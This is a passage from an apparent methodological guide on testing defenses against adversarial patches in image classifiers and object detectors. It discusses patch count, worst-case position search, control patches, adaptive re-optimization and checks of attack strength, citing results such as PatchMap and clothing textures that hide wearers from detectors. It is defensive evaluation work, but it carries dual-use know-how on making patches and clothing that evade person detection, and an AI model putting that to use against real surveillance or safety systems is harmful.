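| Defense | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 |
| SAC | 61.92 | 58.51 | 57.33 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 | 81.31 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.23 | 83.10 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 82.09 |
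| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.50 | 68.32 | none |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.16 | 68.91 | none |

They don't state the patch size for each count, so the total patch area may have tripled between one patch and three or stayed the same. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of count. From one patch to three, the nine defenses without a certificate lost 5.1 points on average, the same as the undefended detector, so the extra patches did no special harm to the defenses. PAD's score rose slightly from two patches to three, which suggests that differences of a point or so mean little here.

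The two certified defenses lost almost nothing from one patch to two, but neither has a result for three. Zheng and colleagues note that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. PatchCleanser has the same difficulty, because certifying an image against two patches requires checking every combination of four masks, instead of every pair. With 36 masks, there are 58,905 sets of four different masks, compared with 630 pairs.

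Splitting a patch into smaller ones with the same total area makes certification harder. Xiang and colleagues compared one square covering 2% of the image with two squares of 1% each. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images was 63.2% for the single square and 45.8% for the pair. Zhou and colleagues kept the total at 1% in a case study of HiCert, their 2025 defense that guarantees either a correct label or an alarm. On 5,000 ImageNet images, its certified accuracy fell by less than 4% when they replaced the single square with an arbitrary rectangle or with two squares. False alarms rose by 8.5% with the rectangle and by 14.1% with the two squares, so the number of patches affected false alarms more than the shape did.

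Results from ordinary attacks are less consistent. *SpaNN* (2025), which presents a method for detecting several patches at once, also keeps the attacked area fixed. Several patches did more damage than one on image classifiers, but two did less than one on object detectors. The paper attributes the detector result to making the two patches by rescaling, reshaping and moving patches optimized for use alone. Testers who reuse single patches this way will underestimate the attack and may credit the defense for the attack's weakness.

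Some papers vary the number and size of patches together. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) uses one to four patches in the corners of the image, each covering 1% to 4% of it. A fair comparison of patch counts would keep the total area fixed, for example by comparing one 4% patch with four 1% patches rather than one 1% patch with four 1% patches.

To cover about 2,500 pixels in total, the tester can use one 50×50 square, two 35×35 squares, three 29×29 squares or four 25×25 squares. The tester should optimize multiple patches together and let each have its own pattern. If the positions are random, the tester has to redraw the positions of patches that overlap, because overlap reduces the total area. When four 25×25 squares are placed independently in a 224×224 image, at least two overlap in more than a quarter of draws.

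Random placement also spreads the patches out, so a lower score could come from the distance between them rather than their number. To check this, the tester can start with the four 25×25 squares pushed together to form the original 50×50 square, then widen the gaps in steps of, say, 10 pixels. If the defense fails at even a small gap, it probably depends on finding a single connected region. If it fails only at wide gaps, the more likely cause is that the attack reaches more of the image.

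A second series should keep each patch at its full size and let the total area grow with the number of patches, because an attacker who has printed one patch can easily print three. This series needs a matching set of grey patches for each number of patches tested.

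## Choosing patch positions: random, fixed or worst case

A defense that fails only when the patch is in one part of the image can still get a good average score. How the tester places the patches determines whether the test reveals this weakness. Papers use five kinds of rules for choosing positions, and each estimates something different.

| Position rule | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Fixed corner or centre | Damage at that one place |
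| Uniform random | Average damage when the attacker can't choose the place |
| Tied to the object | Damage by someone who wears the patch or sticks it on the object |
| Chosen by search | Damage by an attacker who can try a given number of places |
| Every position on a grid | A map of the damage, and the worst case for that patch on that grid |

A fixed position is easy to reproduce, but results there are a poor guide to results elsewhere, as Rao and colleagues found with a traffic-sign model they trained at a single position. Random positions give a good estimate of the average attack success rate, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points when each of 1,000 images gets one random position. But an attacker with a printed sticker can choose where to put it, and may succeed far more often than that average.

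Rules that place the patch relative to an object often exclude some positions. The face recognition attack in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) can put the patch anywhere on the face except over the key facial features. Testers should state such exclusions, because the worst permitted position may be much less harmful than the worst position overall.

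### What PatchMap contains

PatchMap, the study of patch positions by Kimhi and colleagues, uses the grid rule. They pasted ready-made ImageNet-Patch squares, without rotation, on ImageNet photographs at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, spaced two pixels apart on each axis. They used the original 50×50 size and copies shrunk to 25×25 and 10×10 pixels. For every position, they recorded the label that a standard ResNet-50 predicted and its confidence.

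They give conflicting figures for the dataset's size. The main text describes using all 50,000 validation images and all ten patches, which would require 18.8 billion predictions, yet it reports only 110 million forward passes. A table note in the journal version by Kimhi and colleagues gives the actual design: 2,000 images, two patches ("Plate" and "Guitar"), three sizes and 12,544 positions, or 150,528,000 placements. Kimhi and colleagues also confirm in their reply to the reviewers that the first public release covers only a few of the patches.

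The 110 million forward passes fit this smaller design because Kimhi and colleagues skipped positions where the patch would extend past the edge of the image. That leaves 7,744 positions for the largest patch, 10,000 for the middle one and 11,664 for the smallest, for a total of about 118 million passes. The stated download size of about 1.5 GB also fits 12,000 result maps much better than the 1.5 million files described in the text. A release with 6.5 billion predictions is planned.

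Kimhi and colleagues chose the two patches after trying all ten on 50 images. Of the images the model classified correctly without a patch, "Guitar" fooled it in at least one position on 94%, "Plate" on 84%, and the other eight on 76% to 83%. PatchMap therefore covers two of the stronger patches rather than typical ones.

In the same trial, a spacing of two pixels gave the same results as a spacing of one. Kimhi and colleagues attribute this to the first layer of ResNet-50, which moves across the image in steps of two pixels. Testers should repeat the check on other models. In a vision transformer with 16×16-pixel tiles, for example, a one-pixel shift can push the edge of a patch into another tile.

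### Random positions against the worst position

PatchMap's first measure is the attack success rate at each position (k, l):

ASR(k, l) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ ŷᵢ(k, l) ≠ yᵢ ]

Here N is the number of images the model classifies correctly without a patch, yᵢ is the label of image i, and ŷᵢ(k, l) is the prediction with the patch at (k, l). The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. Plotting the result over the grid shows which patch positions are dangerous on average.

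Because objects appear in different places, the dangerous positions also differ from image to image. The second measure therefore starts from sᵢ, the share of positions at which image i is misclassified, and counts the images for which this share exceeds q:

ASR_q = (1/N) Σᵢ [ sᵢ > q ]

An image that fails at 3,000 of the 12,544 positions has a share of 0.24, so it counts at q = 0.2 but not at q = 0.3. At q = 0, the measure gives the share of images that fail at some position. The area under the whole curve, from q = 0 to q = 1, equals the average of sᵢ, which is the success rate at a random position. A tester who publishes this curve thus reports the average and the worst case together. (The formula divides by all 12,544 positions, so anyone who recomputes it should check how the files mark the skipped ones.)

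The table shows how far apart the two figures are on ResNet-50.

| Patch | Random position | Some position |
|---|---|---|
| "Plate", 50×50 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| "Guitar", 50×50 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| "Plate", 25×25 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| "Guitar", 25×25 | 0.19 | 0.82 |

At the larger size, "Plate" is the stronger patch at random positions, but "Guitar" is stronger at the worst position. Dividing the first column by the second gives a rough explanation. On images where the patch can succeed at all, "Plate" succeeds at about 46% of positions, compared with 34% for "Guitar". "Guitar" can succeed on more images, but its position matters more. The ranking of two defenses could likewise depend on whether they are tested at random or worst-case positions.

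The random-position figures also understate the danger of small patches. Halving the side length of "Plate" halves its success at random positions but lowers it by only 5 points at the worst position. Even at 10×10 pixels, about 0.2% of the image, "Plate" fools the model from at least one position on 69% of images, and "Guitar" does so on 71%.

The 0.84 and 0.94 reported for 2,000 images are identical to the results of the 50-image trial, where chance alone would move them by several points. Kimhi and colleagues may have used one set of numbers twice, so the true values for 2,000 images could be slightly different. A gap of 45 points or more is still much too large to be due to sampling chance.

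The map may also understate the model's vulnerability near the edges of the image. Pintor and colleagues optimized the patches with their centres at most 68 pixels from the centre of the image, and about 39% of PatchMap's positions for the 50×50 patch lie outside that range. A low success rate at those positions could mean that the model is robust there or that the patches were not optimized for them.

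### Guessing the worst position

Trying thousands of positions per image takes a lot of computation, so Kimhi and colleagues also tested a shortcut. They used a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as a type of object or as background, to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to an object. They then placed the patch over the area where these probabilities had the largest sum. This method requires no access to the attacked classifier and adds about 40% to the running time.

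They compared it with random placement and with the best of four fixed offsets from the centre. The table gives success rates for the 50×50 "Plate" patch.

| Model | Fixed | Random | Guided by segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

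Kimhi and colleagues report that guided placement gains an average of 8 points over random placement, but the average gain is 6 points on the four standard models in this table. On ResNet-50, guided placement gains only 7 points over random placement, compared with 45 for the worst position, so it can't replace a worst-case test.

On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, guided placement raises the attack success rate from 0.36 to 0.39. The tables have no confidence intervals, but the increase is probably real, because success also rises with the "Guitar" patch (0.24 to 0.30) and the typewriter patch (0.21 to 0.26). PatchMap has no map for this model, so the success rate at the worst position could be anywhere above 0.39.

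The fixed rule scores below random placement on every model here, even though it uses the best of four positions. If Kimhi and colleagues had picked the best position separately for each image, the attack would have had four chances per image and would probably have beaten a single random placement. They more likely picked one position for the whole dataset. A paper that reports a "best" position should state whether it was chosen for each image or for the whole dataset.

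Other evidence on guided placement is even weaker. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) compared patches on image regions that were important to the network's prediction with patches on unimportant ones. Patches on important regions had a slight advantage, but it was not statistically significant. Placing the patch in the same type of location as during its optimization mattered more.

In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) learned a distribution of harmful patch positions for each model instead of a single position, and found that these distributions were similar across models. An attacker can therefore learn the distribution on one model and use it to attack another with fewer queries. A tester can do the same when the defended model is slow to run.

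### Why a search needs a stated budget and a control patch

An attack that tries more positions will find more failures, even if the patch is weak. If each position independently had a 5% chance of success, the best of n positions would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

The same patch on the same model would have a success rate of 5% with one try and 64% with n = 20 tries.

Results at different positions are not independent, because neighbouring positions cover almost the same pixels and some images are easier to fool than others. If the 5% came from one image in twenty that failed at every position, 20 tries would still succeed on only 5% of images. PatchMap's data lie between that case and full independence, and its maps let a tester calculate the success rate for any number of random tries. An image that fails at 1% of positions has a 1% chance of being fooled in one try, 18%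 in 20 tries and 95% in 300.

Evaluations should therefore report the search budget with the score: the number of positions tried per image, the number of restarts, and whether the attacker re-optimized the patch at each position. A curve of attack success at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 positions is better, because it also shows whether success was still rising when the search stopped.

A control patch is just as important, because hiding part of the picture does much more damage in some places than in others. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, covered parts of 32×32 traffic signs with a blank 9×9 square. The square reduced an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy by about 3% at the border, but raised its error to between 50% and 59% at each of the four central positions. Speed limits of 30, 50 and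 80 look the same when the digits are hidden. A search that includes the centre would find this weakness with any patch, adversarial or not.

The control patch has to get the same position search as the adversarial patch. Suppose an adversarial patch fools a defended model on 70% of images at the worst of 100 positions, and a grey patch fools it on 60% at the worst of its own 100 positions. The adversarial content then adds only 10 percentage points. If the grey patch were tested at one random position instead and fooled the model on 8% of images, the content would appear to add 62 points. PatchMap has no such control, so its 0.84 and 0.94 include an unknown number of images on which a plain square would also have fooled the model.

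In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did test a matching control at each position. They attacked a robot controller that predicts how the scene will change and chooses its actions from camera images. The patch covered about 6.5% of the input and sat in one corner of the main camera view. Without a patch, the robot completed 97.65% of its simulated tasks. The table shows its success with three kinds of patch, over 40 tasks with 50 trials each.

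| Patch | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 81.45 | 97.55 | 96.20 | 93.80 |
| Optimized for the upper left, then moved | 0.00 | 93.50 | 94.85 | 95.00 |
| Optimized for the corner where it is tested | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Noise alone causes a 16-point drop in the upper left and almost none in the upper right, so a single control for all corners would have been misleading. The middle row shows that this patch doesn't work in three of the corners, but not that those corners are safe, because Lu and colleagues had optimized the patch for one exact position. Pintor and colleagues shifted theirs at random during optimization, so this problem probably affects PatchMap less.

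### Making the search affordable

Testing every PatchMap position for one 50×50 patch on 1,000 images takes 7.7 million forward passes. Testing a defense that runs its classifier hundreds of times per image, as PatchCleanser can, might take billions.

Using a plain grey patch to choose the position before optimizing any pixels can reduce the computation needed. In the attack they used for training, Wu and colleagues found the worst position for a grey rectangle and only then optimized the pixels there. Trying every position is still slow, since a 70×70 square fits into a 224×224 image in 24,025 places. Their faster version used the gradient of the loss to pick 30 candidate positions on faces, or 10 on traffic signs, and tried the grey rectangle only there. Against adversarial stickers on stop signs, the model trained with the full search got over 90% right and the one trained with the faster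 search got about 85%. The test used 40 signs, so the difference is only about two signs.

*InfraQR* (2026), which presents an attack on models that interpret infrared images, also chooses positions with a grey patch and then uses the same position for all the attacks it compares. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't give a worst case, because the position is where covering part of the image does the most harm, and an adversarial patch may do more damage elsewhere.

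Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared ways of placing blank masks on training images, which gives some idea of how much searching is enough. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, they trained classifiers for PatchCleanser on images with two masks each. With random masks, a ResNet reached a certified accuracy of 77.1% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to 79.6% with masks on the regions that mattered most to the prediction, and to 85.1% when they tried all 666 combinations and used the one with the highest loss. A greedy search reached 84.3% with only 26 forward passes per image. It found the worst large mask, refined it with smaller ones, and then repeated both steps for the second mask.

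The same coarse-to-fine approach suits patches. On a 224×224 image, a 50×50 patch has 121 positions at a spacing of 16 pixels. Testing those, and then 24 positions close to each of the three worst, takes fewer than 200 forward passes instead of 7,744. A tester can first run this search on PatchMap's stored results for ResNet-50, which requires no forward passes, and count how many vulnerable images it misses.

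### Searching for position and content together

Rao and colleagues moved the patch while they optimized it. Their attack starts with random pixels at a random position outside the excluded centre of the image. At each step it changes the pixels to raise the loss, then tries the patch two pixels up, down, left and right. If any of these moves raises the loss further, the attack makes the one that raises it most, unless the patch would then touch the excluded centre. After the last step, the attack keeps the version with the highest loss. A variant that needs less computation tries only one random direction per step.

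One model was trained with each position rule, and every model was tested under every rule. The table gives the percent error on CIFAR-10, with 33 attempts per image.

| Patches in training | Test: fixed | Test: random | Test: one-direction search | Test: four-direction search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fixed position | 63.4 | 82.1 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| Random positions | 51.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
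| One-direction search | 40.4 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| Four-direction search | 27.9 | 39.6 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

For the model trained on random positions, searching adds only 2.4 points to the error. But the random attack also searches, since each of its 33 attempts starts at a new position and the worst result counts. With only three attempts of 50 steps each, that model's error was 16.8% at random positions and 25.7% with the four-direction search. A paper that reports results for "random positions" should therefore state how many positions were tried per image.

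More random attempts also exposed more failures, without any directed search. When Rao and colleagues raised the number of random attempts from 3 to 30, with 100 steps each, the same model's error rose from 18.1% to 33.0%. Each attempt had new starting pixels as well as a new position, so the increase can't be attributed to position alone.

Training with a position search appears to give the best defense in the last row of the table, but that model also used the most computation. Rao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 forward passes per training patch. On CIFAR-10, the model trained on random positions had an error of 35.7% against the four-direction search, compared with 56.5% for the model trained with that search. On traffic signs, training with the one-direction search gave the lowest error, 10.4%, compared with 20.0% for random positions.

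Varying the patch's position during training can matter more than making the patch adversarial. Rao and colleagues attacked models trained on the traffic signs with patches at random positions. The model trained on plain noise patches at random positions had an error of 69.2%, while the model trained on adversarial patches at one fixed position had an error of 85.6%.

### Holding out positions when training has searched them

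If the training attack could place the patch anywhere in the image, every position is part of the threat the model was trained against. Testing that model with a better position search is worthwhile, but it measures resistance to a stronger attack, not to unseen positions. To test unseen positions, the developer has to exclude part of the image from the search during training.

Rao and colleagues' models already have such a region. An 8×8 patch fits into a 32×32 image in 625 positions, and 289 of these overlap the central area that training avoided. A test there would use new positions, but they are also the ones most likely to hide the object, which is why Rao and colleagues excluded the centre. The test therefore needs a grey control patch.

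A cleaner test reserves a region that is no more important than the rest, such as a strip along one side. The developer trains two copies of the defense, one with the search for patch positions limited to the area outside the strip and one with the search covering the whole image. The tester then attacks both copies inside the strip with the same search budget. If the first copy does much worse than the second, the defense depends on being trained on patches in those positions.

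Random flips and crops can move training patches into positions reserved for testing. If the training code flips images after pasting the patch, a patch from the left side ends up on the right, so the developer has to reserve both sides or flip before pasting. Logging the final position of every training patch also helps, because a position that was allowed in training may still have been rare. Rao and colleagues found that the search tended to move patches to particular places on their trained models.

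### Certificates cover every position

Certified defenses don't need to be tested on held-out positions for patches within their stated size, because the proof covers every position. The nine 100×100 masks that Saha and colleagues used cover all 34,596 positions a 39×39 patch can take in a 224×224 image. Measuring certified accuracy therefore doesn't require a search budget or an assumption about where the attacker will place the patch.

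Saxena and colleagues show how much this can differ from a test at random positions. They ran PatchCleanser with an ordinarily trained network on 2,000 traffic-sign images. With a patch covering 2.4% of the image at a random position, PatchCleanser classified 72.8% of the images correctly but could certify only 1.7%. The 72.8% is probably too optimistic because the patches were optimized against the network without the defense. The 1.7% is only a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

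Training the network on masked images narrowed the range to between 53.5% and 80.9%. Position matters again when the patch is larger than the certified size. If a patch is one pixel too wide for PatchCleanser's masks, there are about 4% of positions where no mask covers it completely. A single random position would usually miss these positions, so a search should start with them.

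## Optimizing the patch again for each defense and each condition

A tester has to optimize the patch again for each size, shape, position and defense, because an old patch can fail under new conditions even without a defense.

Niederhut (2023) measured this in *Area is all you need*, using printed T-shirts and an undefended YOLOv2 detector. Niederhut optimized one patch at 30% of the size of a person's bounding box and another at 20%, then printed each in two sizes. The table shows the share of video frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer.

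| Patch | Printed at 35×25 cm | Printed at 25×19 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized at the larger size | 43% | 22% |
| Optimized at the smaller size | 0% | 2% |

The patch optimized at the larger size lost half its success when printed smaller. The one optimized at the smaller size hardly worked even at that size, so optimizing a patch for a test cell doesn't guarantee a good patch for that cell. Niederhut suspects that useful gradients are hard to find for very small patches. Each figure comes from one shirt and about 200 frames of one person. To avoid relying on a weak patch, a tester can try every finished patch in every cell, which takes only forward passes, and keep the score of the most harmful one for each cell.

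Changing the model can also make a patch fail. A clothing pattern that Niederhut optimized on YOLOv2 hid its wearer from that detector in 89% of frames, but never from YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, although neither had a defense. Scale is a plausible reason why printed patches failed in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), since digital checks showed that the patches were extremely sensitive to it. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, patch success also depended heavily on the scales used in optimization.

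### Three attacks on the same defense

A third option, between transferred patches and adaptive attacks, is to optimize the patch on the undefended model. The undefended model is the same network with the defense switched off or, if the defense is a training method, a copy trained normally.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran all three kinds of attack on Faster R-CNN, using adversarial clothing textures instead of patches. As in the tests of PBCAT, they put the clothes on a rendered 3D figure. They optimized the texture pixel by pixel, in 100 passes over 376 background scenes, and tested it in 130 others. The table shows AP@0.5 for two defended versions of the detector. One is AdvOD, the noise-trained detector that PBCAT later improved on, and the other uses feature norm clipping (FNC).

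| Texture | Noise-trained detector | Detector with FNC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.72 | 89.05 |
| Transferred from the other defended detector | 69.12 | 22.30 |
| Optimized on the undefended detector | 62.65 | 7.59 |
| Optimized on the tested detector (adaptive) | 5.97 | 0.91 |

The noise-trained detector looks fairly robust until the attacker optimizes a texture against it. It was trained only with faint noise over the whole image (at most 4/255 of the full range per pixel), not with patches, so the fall from 62.65 to 5.97 doesn't show how a detector trained with patches would perform.

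The 5.97 is also much lower than AdvOD's adaptive scores of 30.5 on AdvTexture and 39.6 on AdvCaT, probably because this texture didn't have to form a repeating tile or look like camouflage. PBCAT scored 60.2 and 56.4 against those two restricted textures, so it may score lower against an unrestricted one.

Li and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on patch-trained detectors. They trained three detectors with PBCAT, optimized an AdvPatch on each, and tested every patch on all three.

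| Tested detector | Its own patch | Patches from the other two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.6 | 80.7 (from FCOS), 83.1 (from DN-DETR) |
| FCOS | 58.0 | 80.0 (from Faster R-CNN), 79.3 (from DN-DETR) |
| DN-DETR | 56.3 | 69.2 (from Faster R-CNN), 59.9 (from FCOS) |

FCOS scores about 80 against transferred patches and looks nearly as robust as Faster R-CNN. But it falls to 58.0 against a patch optimized for it, while Faster R-CNN still scores 77.6 against its own. Testing with transferred patches alone would not have shown this gap of almost 20 points between two detectors trained by the same method.

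### One set of clothes against nine defenses

Zhang and colleagues tested seven more defenses with the texture made for the undefended detector, and it lowered each to 5.32 AP or less. They then optimized a texture jointly on the undefended detector, the noise-trained detector and the detector with FNC. None of the nine defenses scored above 17.24 AP against this texture in simulation.

They also printed all four textures on cloth, had them made into shirts and trousers, and filmed two people turning around in them. An attack counted as successful on a frame if the detector reported no person in the right place with confidence above 0.5. The table shows success rates in percent for each set of clothes. Two defenses are new here. IDBD filters out regions with high entropy and steep pixel changes, and UDF surrounds the image with a specially trained frame.

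| Defense | Made for the undefended detector | Made for the noise-trained detector | Made for FNC | Joint texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| Noise training | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 |
| FNC | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 78.91 | 13.28 | 82.81 |
| IDBD | 25.00 | 50.78 | 56.25 | 69.53 |
| SAC | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| APE | 92.19 | 65.62 | 75.00 | 94.53 |
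| UDF | 72.66 | 71.09 | 33.59 | 81.25 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 96.88 | 87.50 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |

Clothes made for the noise-trained detector succeed against it in more than three quarters of frames. A tester who printed only the clothes made for the undefended detector would instead conclude that noise training stops the attack in about 19 out of 20 frames. The joint set has a success rate of at least 64.84% against each of the nine defenses, and more than 80% when the wearer faces the camera.

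LGS and IDBD also appear to work against the first set of clothes but fail against the joint set, although Zhang and colleagues didn't optimize that texture on either of them. They never tested seven of the nine defenses against a texture made for them, so a dedicated attack might be even more effective.

SAC and NAPGuard have the same success rates as the undefended detector in all four columns. They apparently didn't change the outcome on any frame, probably because they were built to find patches, not patterned clothes. All the rates in the table are multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 frames. Many of these frames show the same person at slightly different angles, so differences of a few points mean little.

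### Robustness or a missing gradient

Zheng and colleagues compared ordinary and adaptive patches against the defenses in APDE. If a defense's own paper included an adaptive attack, they used that attack, and otherwise they designed one.

| Defense | Adaptive attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | From its own paper | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | From its own paper | Hit harder than DIFFender |
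| LGS | Rewards smooth patches | Easily bypassed |
| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | Rewards patches that the defense misses | Weakened |
| PAD | Keeps the patch similar to its surroundings | Largely unaffected |
| DIFFender | From its own paper | Relatively robust |
| Zmask, Jedi | From their own papers | Relatively robust |

PAD's good result is weak evidence of its robustness. PAD relies on the Segment Anything Model, a large network that divides an image into objects, and Zheng and colleagues could not compute gradients through it. They instead used an attack that made the patch blend in with its surroundings, a restriction that could make the patch weaker than one from an ordinary attack. An attack without gradients would be a better test, but it can take more than 100,000 runs of the model. PAD takes about 32 seconds per image, so that many runs would take over five weeks.

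DIFFender uses a diffusion model, an image generator whose output is partly random. Zheng and colleagues credit this randomness for DIFFender's resistance to attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a general guide to testing defenses against adversarial inputs, recommends first running the attack with the random choices fixed. If the attack still fails, something is probably wrong with it. Once it works, the tester can turn the randomness back on and average the gradient over several random draws at each step.

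The explanation for Zmask and Jedi is more convincing. Zmask looks for abnormally strong activity inside the network, and Jedi looks for high entropy in the image. Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch without these properties evades the defense but also does less damage.

Zhang and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in their 2026 paper on spectral decomposition. Their defense, ASD, blurs regions with strong contrast at any of several spatial frequencies. To evade it, they limited the patch's pixels to a narrow range around mid-grey. This patch lowered the defended detector to 58.78 AP, while an unrestricted patch lowered the undefended detector to 36.99. The patch made to evade ASD therefore did about 22 points less damage, at least with this attack. Such protection has limits, though, as Jedi scored only 5.32 AP against the clothing texture, even though that texture was made for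 the undefended detector.

The same paper reports results under adaptive attacks for four of the defenses in APDE. The table lists these results next to APDE's averages for ordinary patches, all on Faster R-CNN.

| Defense | Ordinary patches (APDE) | Adaptive AdvPatch |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 85.81 | 47.00 |
| LGS | 80.55 | 24.76 |
| Jedi | 68.08 | 64.40 |
| SAC | 65.78 | 57.72 |
| None | 46.37 | 36.99 |

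The two best defenses against ordinary patches are the two worst against adaptive ones. The columns come from different photographs and patches, and APDE changed how LGS fills in the regions it finds, so the size of each drop is unreliable. But a defense's rank against ordinary patches is a poor guide to its rank against adaptive ones.

SAC's score of 57.72 probably overstates its robustness. Zhang and colleagues ran the real defense to compute the loss, but computed the gradient as if SAC left the image unchanged. This shortcut works well when a defense changes an image only slightly. SAC blacks out whole squares, so the gradient contains no information about how to avoid the masking. The attack on NAPGuard was stronger, with an extra loss term that targeted its patch detector. The difference between their scores may therefore come from the attacks rather than the defenses.

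### Checking that the attack was strong enough

The simplest check is to double the number of optimization steps and see whether the attack success rate rises, which would mean the attack had not finished. The 2019 guide also advises at least ten random starting points, because extra steps alone can miss many successful attacks. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) gives an example with faint whole-image noise. Attacks with 100 steps lowered a model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The 52.9% figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so most of the drop is probably real.

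The attack's success rate should also rise with the patch's area. In *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), separately optimizing the patch for every image and position succeeded on 27%, 50% and 60% of small pictures of clothing for patches with sides of 4, 5 and 6 pixels. A patch that covers the entire image should succeed every time, and if it doesn't, the attack is broken.

For patches made for a single image, there is a stricter rule. Suppose every pixel of a small mask m₁ also belongs to a larger mask m₂. Then

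max over p of L( f((1 − m₂)·x + m₂·p), y ) ≥ max over p of L( f((1 − m₁)·x + m₁·p), y )

because the larger patch can contain the smaller one and fill the rest of its area with the image's own pixels. The model then receives exactly the same image. If a small patch fools the model on some image and a larger one around it doesn't, the larger attack fell short. The tester can fix this by starting the larger attack from the smaller patch.

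The rule raises doubts about a result from *Adversarial Pixel Masking*. The defense scored 88.6 against patches of its training size and 82.5 against a smaller patch. If the patches were specific to each image and had the same centre, a thorough attack at the training size should also have lowered the score to about 82.5.

The rule has two exceptions. A universal patch can't reproduce the hidden pixels of every image, and a defense that is told the patch size may respond differently to the larger patch.

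A similar check restricts the pixel values instead of the area, and it also works for universal patches. Zhang and colleagues attacked ASD in several ways, using both an ordinary Faster R-CNN and a noise-trained one.

| AdvPatch attack | ASD, ordinary detector | ASD, noise-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized on the undefended detector | 83.75 | 93.21 |
| Adaptive, gradient through the whole system | 71.68 | 90.04 |
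| Adaptive, with a penalty on contrast that ASD detects | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Adaptive, with pixels limited to a narrow range | 58.78 | 92.71 |

The attack through the whole system could have chosen the same low-contrast pixels, so with perfect optimization it would have lowered the score to 58.78 or less. It only reached 71.68, so following the gradient of the complete defense isn't always enough to find the strongest attack. The strongest attack also depends on the detector. The narrow pixel range is the most harmful on the ordinary detector but the least harmful of the three adaptive attacks on the noise-trained one. Zhang and colleagues rightly report the lowest score in each case, but they tried only one weight for the contrast penalty, so 88.00 may still be too high.

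An adaptive attack should also beat transferred and gradient-free attacks, and the 2019 guide recommends checking this image by image. If a transferred patch succeeds on images where the adaptive one fails, the adaptive attack needs to be improved.

Checking the undefended model is also useful. In Li and colleagues' tests, undefended FCOS scored 53.9 against its own AdvPatch, while the AdvOD version scored 29.9 against its own. Noise training may have made FCOS more vulnerable to patches, or the attack on the undefended version may have been too weak. Running AdvOD's patch on the undefended detector could help settle this, because a score well below 53.9 would mean that the original attack was too weak.

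Passing these checks doesn't prove that no better attack exists. The 2019 guide calls its own list neither necessary nor sufficient.

### What re-optimization costs and how to reduce it

The main objection to re-optimizing every cell is the amount of computation. Making one universal patch on one model with the ImageNet-Patch recipe takes 100,000 gradient computations, so a grid of 144 cells would take 14.4 million for each defense, with a single target class. Optimizing patches for individual images can take even more. A 6×6 patch fits into a 28×28 picture in 529 positions, so the exhaustive search in *Minority Reports Defense*, with up to 150 steps per position, could take 79,350 steps for one image. Searching for the position during optimization also adds computation. Li and colleagues calculate that trying t positions at each of k steps takes k × (1 + t) passes per object.

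A tester with limited compute can combine weak attacks in many cells with strong attacks in a few. Any patch, however weak, sets an upper limit on the defense's worst-case score in its cell, so the tester first runs all existing patches in all cells. Where the defense fails, a stronger attack would only confirm the failure. The tester can then optimize new patches for the cells that look safest. If existing patches defeat the defense in 100 of the 144 cells, only 44 need new ones, and the compute needed for optimization falls by more than two thirds.

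Zhang and colleagues took this approach in their clothing study, optimizing textures against only the two defenses that had scored above 7 AP with the texture made for the undefended detector. This is enough to show that all nine defenses fail, but it can distort a ranking. On FCOS, they call UDF the strongest defense, with 6.74 AP, ahead of noise training with 5.24. But they tested UDF with only the non-adaptive texture and noise training with an adaptive one, so the order could easily reverse if they tested both with adaptive textures.

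Starting from an existing patch can save optimization steps. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023), stretching a finished 70×70 patch to 112×112 pixels raised its success rate from 74.2% to 88.4% without any new optimization. A patch optimized at the larger size did even better, so the tester should optimize the stretched patch further before using it. Some runs should also start from random patches, in case the old pattern leads the optimizer to a weak solution.

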